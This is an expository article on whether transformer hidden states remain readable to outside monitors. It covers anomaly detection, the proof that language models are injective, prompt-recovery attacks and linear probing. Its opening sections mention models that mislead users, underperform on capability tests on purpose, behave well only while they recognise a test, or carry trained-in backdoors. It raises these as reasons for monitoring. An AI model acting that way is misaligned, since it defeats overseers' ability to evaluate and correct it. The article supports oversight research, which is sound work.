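# Whether the internal representations of deep networks stay readable to outside monitors

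## What a monitor sees inside a deep network

A deep network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of numerical steps called layers. Between layers, the network holds its intermediate results as vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Large language models are deep networks that take text as input and predict the next piece of text. Their developers design the training process, and training determines the steps. As Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, in almost all cases the developers do not understand how the resulting network does what it does.

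A monitor is a person, a program or a second model that watches a network from outside to flag trouble. The simplest kind reads only the network's input and output text. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because some dangerous behaviour may not show in the text. For example, a model may mislead its users or deliberately do badly in a test of its abilities. A monitor that also has access to the vectors between the layers has much more information. How useful that information is depends on whether the vectors stay readable, a word people use for several different properties.

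### One prompt on its way through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. The easiest way to see what such a network exposes to a monitor is to follow one prompt through it. This one is a riddle that Wang and Reid (2026) use in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*:

> Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is

The country is Italy, which appears in neither the prompt nor a correct continuation ("the euro"). So a model that solves the riddle rather than guessing must represent Italy internally.

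A transformer works on tokens, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) defines as units that can be whole words or smaller pieces of words. If each word of the riddle is one token and the colon is another, the riddle has thirteen tokens. The model looks up each token's row in a large table of learned numbers, and a copy of that row becomes the starting vector at the token's position. The vector may have a few hundred entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. At this point, "boot" has the same vector it would have in a sentence about hiking.

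Then come the layers. Qwen3.6-27B, the ordinary transformer that Wang and Reid take as their baseline, has 64 of them. Each layer updates the vector at every position, and the vector that stands at one position after a given layer is a hidden state, also called an activation. (In a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers several times, one has to say which time round as well.) Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write $x_i^l$ for the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$ and split the work of a layer into two additions:

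$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^l = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

"Attn" stands for attention, the one operation that moves information between positions. Several attention heads do this side by side in each layer. For position $i$, a head computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for every position $j$ from the start of the prompt up to $i$ itself. The weights add up to one, and a position gets a large weight if its vector matches the vector at $i$ well, by a measure of match that the head has acquired in training. The head then adds up the vectors in proportion to their weights and multiplies the result by a learned matrix $W_{OV}$:

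$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j^{l-1} W_{OV}$$

The condition $j \le i$ limits where a monitor can find information in the hidden states. "Country" is the eighth token of the riddle and "boot" the twelfth, so no information about the boot can reach the position of "country" at any layer. The network can solve the riddle only at "boot" or at "is", and a monitor that searches for Italy at "country" will fail however good its tools are.

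"FFN" is the feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (these numbers are the neurons), multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back. Ferrando and colleagues set out one common interpretation, in which the first matrix is a bank of pattern detectors and each detector that fires adds its own fixed vector to the hidden state. In a simplified example, heads copy "country" and "shaped like" to the position of "boot", a detector in some middle layer fires on the combination, and the vector it adds stands for Italy. Later layers could combine this with "currency" and arrive at the euro. In real networks, a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, so we shouldn't expect to find one that stands only for Italy.

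Both operations only add to the hidden state, which is therefore the sum of the starting vector and the output of every block so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this sum, called the residual stream, as the channel through which all layers communicate. The stream does no processing itself. Whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer removes it, which seems to make the stream easier to monitor.

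Rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the network's behavior. So the 700th number in a hidden state has no meaning of its own, and a monitor has to look for directions in the space of vectors, which are weighted combinations of many numbers. A feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer network, about a hundred times more neurons have written into the stream than it has dimensions, so many contents have to share the same numbers.

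After the last layer, the network multiplies the hidden state at the final position, "is", by the unembedding matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, a sampling step picks one token, perhaps "the", and the procedure repeats with fourteen tokens instead of thirteen.

### What hidden states show and what text shows

A monitor with full access can record all of this. In a 64-layer model, the riddle produces 13 × 64 = 832 hidden states, each with thousands of numbers, before the model generates a token. The readings are exact, without the noise of brain measurements.

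A monitor that reads text gets thirteen tokens and then one more at each step. The model scores every token in its vocabulary at each step, but the text shows only the one chosen. If the model prints "the euro", the monitor can't tell from that text whether the model first identified the country as Italy or simply tends to put "euro" after any mention of currency and a country. Text does have the large advantage that people can already read it. A model that reasons in writing before it answers may well write that the boot-shaped country is Italy. If that reasoning is what led to the answer, nobody needs the hidden states to learn that the model used this step.

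Hidden states carry far more varied information than the model's text does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) mentions the current word's part of speech, the length of a line in characters, entities such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model's recognition that it is being evaluated. This recognition matters to monitors because a model that recognises a test might behave well only while the test lasts, and its text would give no hint of this.

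But nothing in the 832 hidden states labels a direction as "country", so the monitor has to get the meaning from somewhere else. Finding Italy in a hidden state also does not show that the network uses it. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a concept can be present in hidden states without any causal connection to the output, and that only an intervention (changing the state and watching the answer) can settle the matter. The hidden states show how the network handled this riddle, and a monitor can only extrapolate from them to a prompt that the network has not yet seen. What the network represents about the world may also be wrong. If it had learned that Portugal is shaped like a boot, a monitor could still read its hidden states, but would find Portugal in them.

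### Unusual inputs and unusual mechanisms

One way to define "trouble" precisely is by comparison. Someone collects reference data, a set of inputs on which they trust the network's behaviour, and the monitor flags whatever departs from that data. Such a departure is called an anomaly, a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse.

An anomaly can be an input unlike the reference data. If the reference data consist of direct questions such as "What is the currency of Japan?", the boot riddle is unusual. It is also harmless, and the network may process it in the usual way, by identifying a country and then finding the currency.

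An anomaly can also be an unusual mechanism, meaning that the network produces an output in a way it never did on the reference data. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an informal account of a research plan at the Alignment Research Center, gives an example (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge"). A diamond lies in a vault, cameras point at it, and a model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. Throughout the reference data, the diamond appears on camera because it is still in the vault. In a new case, a robber will replace it with a fake between two frames of video. A good enough model predicts the swap and therefore predicts the same picture as always. The output looks normal, but the model has produced it for a different reason.

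ARC points out that a model might behave anomalously on innocuous inputs and normally on outliers. A detector of unusual inputs may therefore raise a false alarm at the boot riddle and miss a familiar-looking prompt that triggers a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody deliberately trained into the model.

### Four questions about readability

Someone who claims that a network's hidden states are readable may be answering any of four questions. For the riddle they go like this:

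1. Does the information survive? If the prompt had "glove" where it now has "boot", would the hidden state at "is" after, say, layer 50 still come out different?
2. Can an observer with limited means extract it? The observer might use a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict a property from hidden states, in this case whether the country is Italy.
3. Can anyone put it into words? A probe tests for a property that its maker already had in mind. Here the observer starts from the hidden state and has to say what is in it, perhaps with the help of a lens, a map that turns a hidden state into a ranking over words. The hidden state is legible to that observer if tests on the network confirm the words. If the word is "Italy", then putting Japan in its place should change the answer to the yen.
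4. Does an anomaly show? Given the reference data, does something in the hidden states set this case apart, either because the prompt is strange or because the network reached its answer by a strange route?

A yes to one question does not secure a yes to the next.

Data can contain information that a limited observer cannot extract. Encryption is the clearest example. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) imagine an army that intercepts an enemy's encrypted messages. The messages contain the enemy's plans, but the army learns nothing from them without the computing power to break the code.

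An observer can also extract information that no one can describe. For example, a classifier might reliably distinguish hidden states that come before right answers from those that come before wrong ones, even though no one, including its makers, can say what in the vectors it relies on.

A correct description may still leave out the anomaly. In the vault example, a monitor might accurately read "diamond on camera" from the model's hidden states both on ordinary days and on the day of the robbery.

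An anomaly detector must be able to extract some trace of the anomaly from the hidden state, but it does not need to describe that trace in words. If a familiar and an unfamiliar input produce exactly the same hidden state, no monitor that reads only that state can tell them apart. Even when the states differ, the detector may lack the means to extract the difference. Sharkey and colleagues describe monitoring that flags a model for acting on abnormal reasons even where no satisfactory description of those reasons exists. Such a monitor could raise a justified alarm over a hidden state that nobody can interpret, and whoever received the alarm would have to decide whether to stop the model without knowing what the anomaly meant.

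## Whether information about the input survives the layers

Replacing "boot" with "glove" changes the riddle's initial vector at one position and leaves the other twelve the same. Some operations inside the layers can turn different vectors into the same one. So before asking how to read a hidden state, we need to know whether it still differs between the two riddles.

### Measuring what a layer keeps

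Information theory has a measure for this. Let $X$ be a prompt drawn at random from some distribution, and let $Z$ be a hidden state that the network computes from it. The entropy of the prompt,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

is the uncertainty, in bits, of someone who has seen nothing yet. Mutual information is the part of this uncertainty that the hidden state removes:

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z)$$

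Here $H(X \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about the prompt that remains after seeing the hidden state. If the prompt is the boot riddle or the glove riddle with equal probability, $H(X)$ is one bit. A hidden state that differs between the two has one bit of information about the prompt, and a state that is the same for both has none.

The size of the difference does not matter. Two states that differ only in the twelfth decimal place of one number still give the full bit, because the definition assumes an observer who sees every digit and can do any calculation. Usable information, the part a limited observer can extract, may be much smaller.

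Write $Z_l$ for the hidden states at all positions after layer $l$. Each layer works only from the output of the layer before it, so the data processing inequality applies:

$$I(X;Z_{l+1}) \le I(X;Z_l)$$

Later layers can keep or lose information about the input, but they can't add any. This is because an observer who has layer 40's output can run layer 41 on it and learn anything about the prompt that layer 41's output would show.

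The inequality does not hold for a single position. Before the first layer, the vector at "is" is the same in both riddles, so it contains nothing about boots or gloves. Attention then brings in that information from the previous position. A monitor that watches only the last position may therefore find more information about the prompt in later layers than in early ones.

### The dispute over compression

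The inequality allows loss without requiring it, and researchers disagreed for some years about how much occurs. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) argued that during training a network first gains information about the right answer, then loses information about the input that the answer does not need. They held that this second phase, called compression, is why networks do well on new data. This idea is known as the information bottleneck. If it held generally, a monitor would find that the later layers had lost most of the information irrelevant to the network's task.

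Their evidence came from small networks whose neurons used the tanh function, which flattens out near −1 and 1. They estimated mutual information by sorting each neuron's values into bins. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues repeated the measurements in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018) with neurons that do not flatten out at both ends, and the compression phase mostly disappeared. It had appeared in the tanh networks because growing values piled up in the outermost bins. Saxe and colleagues also found networks that did well on new data without compressing.

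*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) showed that the rise and fall of $I(X;Z)$ in the earlier experiments had to come from the bins. Most trained networks are deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same hidden states. If the inputs come from a finite list and each has its own hidden state, then $H(X \mid Z)$ is zero and $I(X;Z)$ equals $H(X)$ in every layer throughout training. If the inputs vary continuously, $I(X;Z)$ is typically infinite. It can't rise and fall in either case. The paper concluded that the earlier curves had tracked clustering, in which the hidden states of similar inputs move closer together.

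A language model has a finite number of possible prompts, so the question of how much information about the input survives the layers becomes a yes-or-no question of whether each prompt has its own hidden state.

### A proof that different prompts get different states

An injective mapping never sends two different inputs to the same output. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that transformer language models are almost surely injective.

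Many readers found that hard to believe, since several parts of a transformer are not injective. Layer normalisation, for example, rescales each vector to a standard size, so a vector and its double come out almost the same. A blog post with the same title as the paper, *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, describes the immediate reaction as "this is nonsense" and says the title may seem misleading or deliberately provocative. Nikolaou and colleagues, who published the paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, answer this objection by distinguishing all possible vectors from those that prompts produce. Squaring is not injective on all numbers, because 3 and −3 both give 9, but it is injective on the list 1, 2, 5. Likewise, a transformer may merge many vectors without merging any two that actual prompts produce.

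The theorem covers transformers in which each position attends only to itself and earlier ones, with a finite vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ and a maximum prompt length $K$. Let $\theta_T$ be the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) after $T$ steps of training, and let $\mathbf{r}(s;\theta_T)$ be the hidden state of prompt $s$ at the last position after the last layer. Then, with probability one over the random starting values of the parameters,

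$$s \neq s' \implies \mathbf{r}(s;\theta_T) \neq \mathbf{r}(s';\theta_T)$$

for all prompts of up to $K$ tokens. The proof has three steps.

The first step is about smoothness. Take the boot riddle $s$ and the glove riddle $s'$ and look at the squared distance between their final states as a function of the parameters:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert \mathbf{r}(s;\theta) - \mathbf{r}(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

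The network's components are real-analytic, which means that near any point a power series reproduces them exactly. Sums, products, quotients and compositions of such functions are also real-analytic, and so is $h$. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. (The argument fails for the ReLU function, $\max(0,x)$, which is zero for every negative number. Many newer models use smooth functions instead.) Nikolaou and colleagues show that $h$ is not zero everywhere by constructing one example. They set a single attention head by hand so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first token where the prompts differ and copies it. The state at "is" then differs between boot and glove.

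The second step concerns the starting values, which developers draw at random from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian. Such a draw has probability zero of landing in a set with zero volume. There are finitely many prompts of up to $K$ tokens, and therefore finitely many pairs of prompts, and the union of finitely many sets with zero volume also has zero volume.

The third step shows that training does not move the parameters into a collision. One step of gradient descent moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training error and $\eta$ is a step size between 0 and 1. This map is locally reversible except on a set of zero volume, so it can't flatten a region of parameter space that has volume into one that has none. The parameters therefore still follow a continuous distribution after any finite number of steps, and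 the probability of a collision remains zero. The same reasoning applies to training on small batches of data.

The last layer's final state is computed from the states of any earlier layer, so no earlier layer can give two prompts the same states at every position either. For a single position in a middle layer, such as "is" after layer 50, the relevant result is in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025). Von Strauss proved that, at each layer, either some pair of prompts collides at the last position for every choice of parameters, or collisions occur only on a set of parameters with zero volume. The two riddles are an example of the first case before layer 1, where "is" has the same vector in both, but not once attention has acted.

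The theorem holds even before training. A network with random parameters maps the boot riddle to its own hidden state without having learned anything about Italy. Injectivity therefore can't show that a network has worked out an answer, or that anyone could read that answer.

The third step of the proof treats parameters as real numbers with unlimited digits and updates as smooth maps. Actual training stores parameters on a finite grid, and developers commonly clip large gradients or use low-precision arithmetic. According to von Strauss, the proof does not cover such operations, and whether injectivity persists under them is an open problem. Because the theorem applies only to an idealised network, evidence for injectivity in real networks has to come from tests.

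### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from English Wikipedia, two collections of mostly web text, and Python code. They recorded each prompt's hidden state at the last position and compared all pairs, about 5 billion. Two states counted as a collision if their distance was below $10^{-6}$. They found no collisions in six models or model families (GPT-2, Gemma 3 and the four in the table below). The table gives the smallest distance between any two states.

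| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |

Even the smallest value is a thousand times the threshold. The distances grow with depth, but this doesn't show that later layers tell prompts apart better, because the hidden states also get longer. When von Strauss divided the distances by the hidden states' average length in Llama and Qwen models, the separation stayed roughly constant across layers.

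Two prompts drawn at random from large corpora are usually about different things, so this is a fairly easy test. For a harder one, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose states lay closest to others, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the states at the last position. With Gemma3-1B's vocabulary, that makes more than 343 billion pairs, and again they found no collisions. But these pairs differ in the last token itself, the position whose states were compared. The hardest pairs should be long prompts whose only difference is small and gets diluted on its way to the last position, and Nikolaou and colleagues did not search for such pairs in either test.

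### Recovering the prompt

If every prompt produces different hidden states, someone who has the states and the model can in principle recover the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm, SIPIT, that does this. It relies on the fact that the state at position $t$ depends only on the tokens up to $t$.

1. Record the hidden states at every position of one layer, and start with an empty prompt.
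2. Pick a candidate for the first token, run the model on it, and compare the state at position 1 of that layer with the recorded one. If they match within a small tolerance, keep the token. Otherwise try another.
3. For each later position, append a candidate to the tokens already recovered, run the model, and compare the state at that position in the same way.
4. Stop after the last position.

With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, recovering the thirteen-token riddle would take at most 13 × 50,000 = 650,000 trials, whereas there are about $10^{61}$ possible prompts of that length. SIPIT also uses gradients to decide which candidates to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 20-token prompts without an error in 28 seconds on average, compared with more than an hour when candidates were tried in random order. The algorithm tolerates noise as long as the noise at each position is less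 than half the distance between the two closest candidates. It also recovered every token from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with parameters rounded to four bits, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

These results depend on having the hidden states at every position of a layer, which makes the task far easier than the theorem might suggest. Once the eleven tokens before "boot" are known, the state at "boot" only has to identify that one token, not the whole riddle. The theorem implies that the last state alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues give no efficient way to recover the prompt from that state and leave the problem to future work.

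The search method matters even when all positions are available. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) attacked GPT-2 Small by adjusting an unconstrained vector at each position by gradient descent until the model's state matched the recorded one. They then tested real tokens near that vector. This recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts from web text exactly. With twice as many optimisation steps and five times as many candidates, the rate rose to 97.5%. SIPIT, which tests real tokens throughout the search, recovered all of 100 such prompts and was 27 to 47 times faster.

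The errors were mostly in common words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and the comma. Those tokens have nearly parallel starting vectors, so a tiny inaccuracy is enough to pick the wrong one. Names, digits and technical terms were recovered almost perfectly. Słowikowski and Majewski could also tell, without seeing the original, whether a recovery had succeeded. They fed the recovered tokens back into the model and measured the accumulated mismatch, which was about ten orders of magnitude larger if any token was wrong.

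A monitor usually has the prompt already and gains little from reconstructing it. But anyone who stores hidden states for later inspection is in effect storing the users' text, and Nikolaou and colleagues argue that the same data-protection duties should apply to hidden states as to the text itself.

Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, addressed the case that SIPIT leaves open. He froze a language model and trained a second network to rebuild the prompt from only the model's last hidden state at the last position. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the second network got 34.8% of the tokens right when prompts were 16 tokens long, 11.2% at 64 tokens and 5.3% at 512. For Badger's own small transformers, it got 5.0% right at 512 tokens when the transformers had been trained to predict the next token and 4.7% when they were untrained.

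Badger concludes that such states contain relatively little information about the input. This doesn't follow in the sense of mutual information, because a decoder may fail only because it is too weak. He accepts that language models are almost certainly injective on any finite dataset, and he proposes to call a model invertible only if someone can find the inverse with a feasible amount of computation, which he sets at about 24 hours on an H100 graphics processor. A control experiment is a reason to take his numbers seriously. The same procedure recovered 33.5% of 512 tokens from a transformer of the same size that he had trained to reproduce its input. So one vector can hold much more of a prompt in recoverable form than next-token training puts there. This makes sense because predicting the next word rarely requires more than a few of the earlier ones.

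Nikolaou and colleagues write that when a probe or an inversion method fails, missing information is not the reason. The evidence supports this for prompts of ordinary length when the states at all positions of a layer are taken together. It can't hold for a single state once the prompt is long enough, because there are then more possible prompts than values the state can take at finite precision.

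### What rounding does to the theorem

A real machine stores each number in a hidden state with a fixed number of bits, often 16. Specifying one token out of 50,000 takes $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, has 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{65{,}536}{15.6} \approx 4{,}200$$

Beyond about 4,200 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible hidden states, so some different prompts must produce the same hidden state. With Llama's actual vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the limit is closer to 3,900. Many current models accept much longer prompts. The theorem avoids this limit only because it assumes hidden states are made of real numbers, and a single real number has enough digits to encode any prompt.

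The count doesn't show which prompts collide, and nearly all possible prompts are gibberish that nobody would type. If ordinary text needed only 3 bits per token (an assumed figure), every ordinary prompt of up to about 21,800 tokens could have its own state. But the calculation is based on a network that uses every available bit pattern perfectly, which no real network does, so collisions could start at much shorter lengths. The limit also applies only to a single state. Each new token adds 15.6 bits to the prompt but another 65,536 bits of hidden state to the layer, so the states at all positions together have enough bits for a prompt of any length.

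Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, turned this kind of counting into a general bound. Suppose a model can't distinguish numbers closer together than $\varepsilon$, and its vectors have $d$ entries and a size of at most $r$. For prompts of $m$ positions, it can then distinguish at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

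inputs, and it can't generate more different outputs than that. The exponent contains $m$, so the limit on the length of text that a model can reproduce from some prompt grows in proportion to the prompt. In their experiments, the bound was less than ten times too high. They use it to explain why models copy text almost perfectly up to a certain length and then fail abruptly.

Rounding can merge states long before the room runs out. Von Strauss works out when it is harmless. If a monitor rounds each of the $d$ numbers to the nearest multiple of $\delta$, no number moves by more than $\delta/2$, so the whole vector moves by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$. Two states at a distance $m$ from each other must therefore stay distinct if

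$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $m$ is now a distance instead of a number of positions. For Llama-3.1-8B, $\sqrt{d}$ is 64. With the smallest last-layer distance in the table above, 0.620, any step below roughly 0.0097 is safe.

To test coarser rounding, von Strauss recorded hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at its normal 16-bit precision and rounded the stored copies. He found no collisions at 8 bits but 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no collisions in 4-bit models, but they had rounded the parameters, and such a network still computes its hidden states at higher precision. For monitoring, this means that compressing stored hidden states too far can make different prompts indistinguishable, even though running a compressed model need not.

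### When long prompts nearly coincide

A year before the injectivity theorem, *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) had already identified the kind of pairs that random sampling misses. The paper compares a prompt with a copy that repeats the last token once more. It proves that, if the influence of position fades with distance, the final states of the two prompts come arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer. This happens because attention computes a weighted average, and adding one more 1 to a sequence of fifty barely changes the average. The result is compatible with injectivity because real numbers can be arbitrarily close without being equal, but on a machine the difference eventually falls below the rounding error.

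Barbero and colleagues asked Gemma 7B to count the ones in a string of ones. At a length of about 50, the last-layer states for a string and for the same string with one more digit were nearly as close as the number format can resolve. With random digits the states converged more slowly, and in a copying task a comma after every third digit kept them well apart. A model's answers can go wrong in a similar way. Barbero and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5, a leading model at the time, for the last digit of a long string of ones that ended in a zero. Gemini began to answer "one" at a length of around 300.

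The averaging comes from softmax, which gives every position some weight. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) compares softmax with sparse attention, which can give some positions a weight of exactly zero. In a six-layer transformer on sequences of 128 to 16,384 tokens, the difference between a sequence and its extended copy quickly approached zero under softmax, but sparse attention could preserve it. This kind of loss therefore depends on a design choice that developers could change.

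Short prompts can also produce nearly identical states if the network has barely learned to distinguish two tokens. *TIDE* (2026) measured the distance between the states produced by sentences that differed in a single token, using a Llama-type model with a billion parameters. For some pairs of tokens with poorly trained starting vectors, the distance stayed small through nearly all layers and widened only in the last few. Because the states still differ, an observer who reads them exactly could tell which of the two tokens was in the input, but a monitor that tolerates some noise might not be able to.

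If two prompts produce the same state at the last position, a monitor that reads only that state can't tell them apart. Whether it misses anything important depends on the layer. In the last layer, this state alone determines the next token's probabilities, so the monitor misses nothing that could have changed them. In a middle layer, the network can still use attention to retrieve the difference between the prompts from earlier positions, so the monitor may miss information that the network later uses.

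## What an observer with limited means can extract

Even if every prompt has its own hidden state, a monitor may be unable to extract anything useful from it. To tell whether a prompt is about Italy, for example, a monitor could in principle look up its hidden state in a list of all possible prompts and their hidden states, but no computer could store such a list. Real monitors are limited to simple calculations, often just a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, so they can use the information only if such a calculation can extract it.

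### Usable information

Xu and colleagues turned this idea into a definition. Let $Y$ be the property the monitor wants to know, for example 1 if the country in the prompt is Italy and 0 if it isn't, and let $Z$ be the hidden state. The observer can choose from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of decoders. A decoder $f$ takes a hidden state $z$ and gives each possible answer $y$ a probability, $f[z](y)$. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the average penalty of the best decoder in the set:

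$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[Z](Y)\right]$$

The penalty, known as log-loss, depends on the probability that the decoder gave to the correct answer. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, 99% costs about 0.014 bits, and 1% costs 6.6 bits. The symbol "inf" stands for the lowest value that the decoders reach or get arbitrarily close to. Decoders can also guess without seeing any hidden state, which gives a second uncertainty, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$. Usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the difference between the two:

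$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z)$$

Xu and colleagues also require that the observer be able to ignore the hidden state, so usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information.

The data processing inequality does not apply to the information a limited observer can use, because an observer of one layer may not be able to compute the next layer itself. Decrypting an intercepted message, for example, creates usable information about the enemy's plans without increasing the message's mutual information with those plans. Similarly, one layer of a network can make information usable to a monitor, and a later layer can make it unusable again.

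### Two bits and their exclusive-or

Suppose a hidden state consists of two independent numbers, $A$ and $B$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The monitor's task is to determine their exclusive-or $Y$, which is 1 if $A$ and $B$ differ and 0 if they are equal. $A$ and $B$ together determine $Y$, so the state has one bit of mutual information with $Y$.

A linear probe computes a score $s = uA + vB + c$ and turns it into a probability that $Y = 1$ with the function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. These are the four equally likely cases:

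| $A$ | $B$ | $Y$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $c$ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $u + v + c$ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $v + c$ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | $u + c$ |

The two scores for $Y = 0$ add up to $u + v + 2c$, and so do the two scores for $Y = 1$. Whatever weights the probe has, its average score $m$ is therefore the same for both answers. The log-loss is $\log_2(1+e^{s})$ when $Y = 0$ and $\log_2(1+e^{-s})$ when $Y = 1$. Both curves bend upwards, so spreading two scores around their average can only increase the loss. The average loss is then at least

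$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+e^{m}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+e^{-m}) \ge 1$$

The probe reaches this minimum of one bit by setting all its weights to zero and outputting one half for every input. An observer who sees nothing can also achieve one bit, so the usable information is $1 - 1 = 0$.

(The choice of score matters here. The rule "answer 1 if at least one of the bits is 1" is linear and gets three of the four cases right. A monitor's developer who looked only at accuracy would see 75% and might think the probe had found something.)

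Now add a layer with two neurons that writes a third number into the state:

$$C = \max(0, A+B) - 2\max(0, A+B-1)$$

When $A + B$ is 0, 1 or 2, $C$ is 0, 1 or 0 respectively, so $C$ is the exclusive-or of $A$ and $B$. A linear probe with the score $20(C - \tfrac{1}{2})$ has a loss of less than 0.0001 bits, and larger weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The usable information has therefore risen from zero to one bit, although the mutual information has stayed at one bit.

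Something similar seems to have happened with Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on move lists from the board game Othello. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares published linear probes of this model. A probe for whether a square is black, white or empty had an accuracy of 0.74, while a probe for whether the disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 0.99. The gap probably arises because colour is an exclusive-or of ownership and turn. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if neither is true. Someone who had tried only the first probe could have concluded that the network barely keeps track of the board.

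### Training and scoring a probe

To build a probe for Italy, a researcher writes a few thousand prompts about countries and labels each one 1 or 0. The researcher then runs the model on them and records the hidden state $h$ at one layer, usually at a fixed position such as the last token. The probe is

$$p(Y = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to reduce the log-loss on the labelled examples. The model's own parameters stay fixed. Researchers who want to compare layers repeat this at each one.

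A probe has to be scored on prompts that were not in its training set, since a vector with thousands of entries offers many ways to fit a few thousand labels by chance. Similar prompts in the training and test sets can still inflate the score. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of how models represent cause and effect, uses pairs of questions that ask whether one thing causes another and then the reverse, and it keeps both questions of a pair in the same set. It also trains probes on shuffled labels as a check, and these probes should score no better than chance.

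If half the test prompts are about Italy, an observer who sees nothing has one bit of uncertainty about whether a given prompt is. If the probe's average loss on these prompts is 0.2 bits, it has extracted 0.8 bits. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that training a probe this way amounts to searching for the best decoder in Xu and colleagues' definition. Many papers instead report accuracy or the AUROC, which is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

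An observer may also be limited by its supply of labelled examples. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating how much information an observer can extract. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and grows with the richness of the decoder set, so halving it takes about four times as many examples. Labelled examples of countries are easy to collect, but a monitor's developers may have few confirmed cases of the behaviour they worry about most.

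### When the probe computes the answer itself

A more powerful probe can often extract more from hidden states. A probe with two neurons can compute $C$ from $A$ and $B$, even if the model under study never did. This may not matter if the monitor only needs $Y$, but it could then have computed $Y$ from the prompt without access to hidden states. The main reason to read hidden states is to find out what the network itself has computed, and a powerful probe's success is poor evidence of that.

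Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check how much a probe does on its own. Suppose the real task is to tell verbs, nouns and other parts of speech apart. A probe could do well by memorising that "walk" is usually a verb, without using anything about its role in the sentence. For the control task, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it fixed, so that "walk" might count as an adjective wherever it appears. Only memorising can help here. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

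$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural network probes with similar accuracy. They also found that probes tagged parts of speech about equally well from a random representation and from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, but were much more selective with ELMo.

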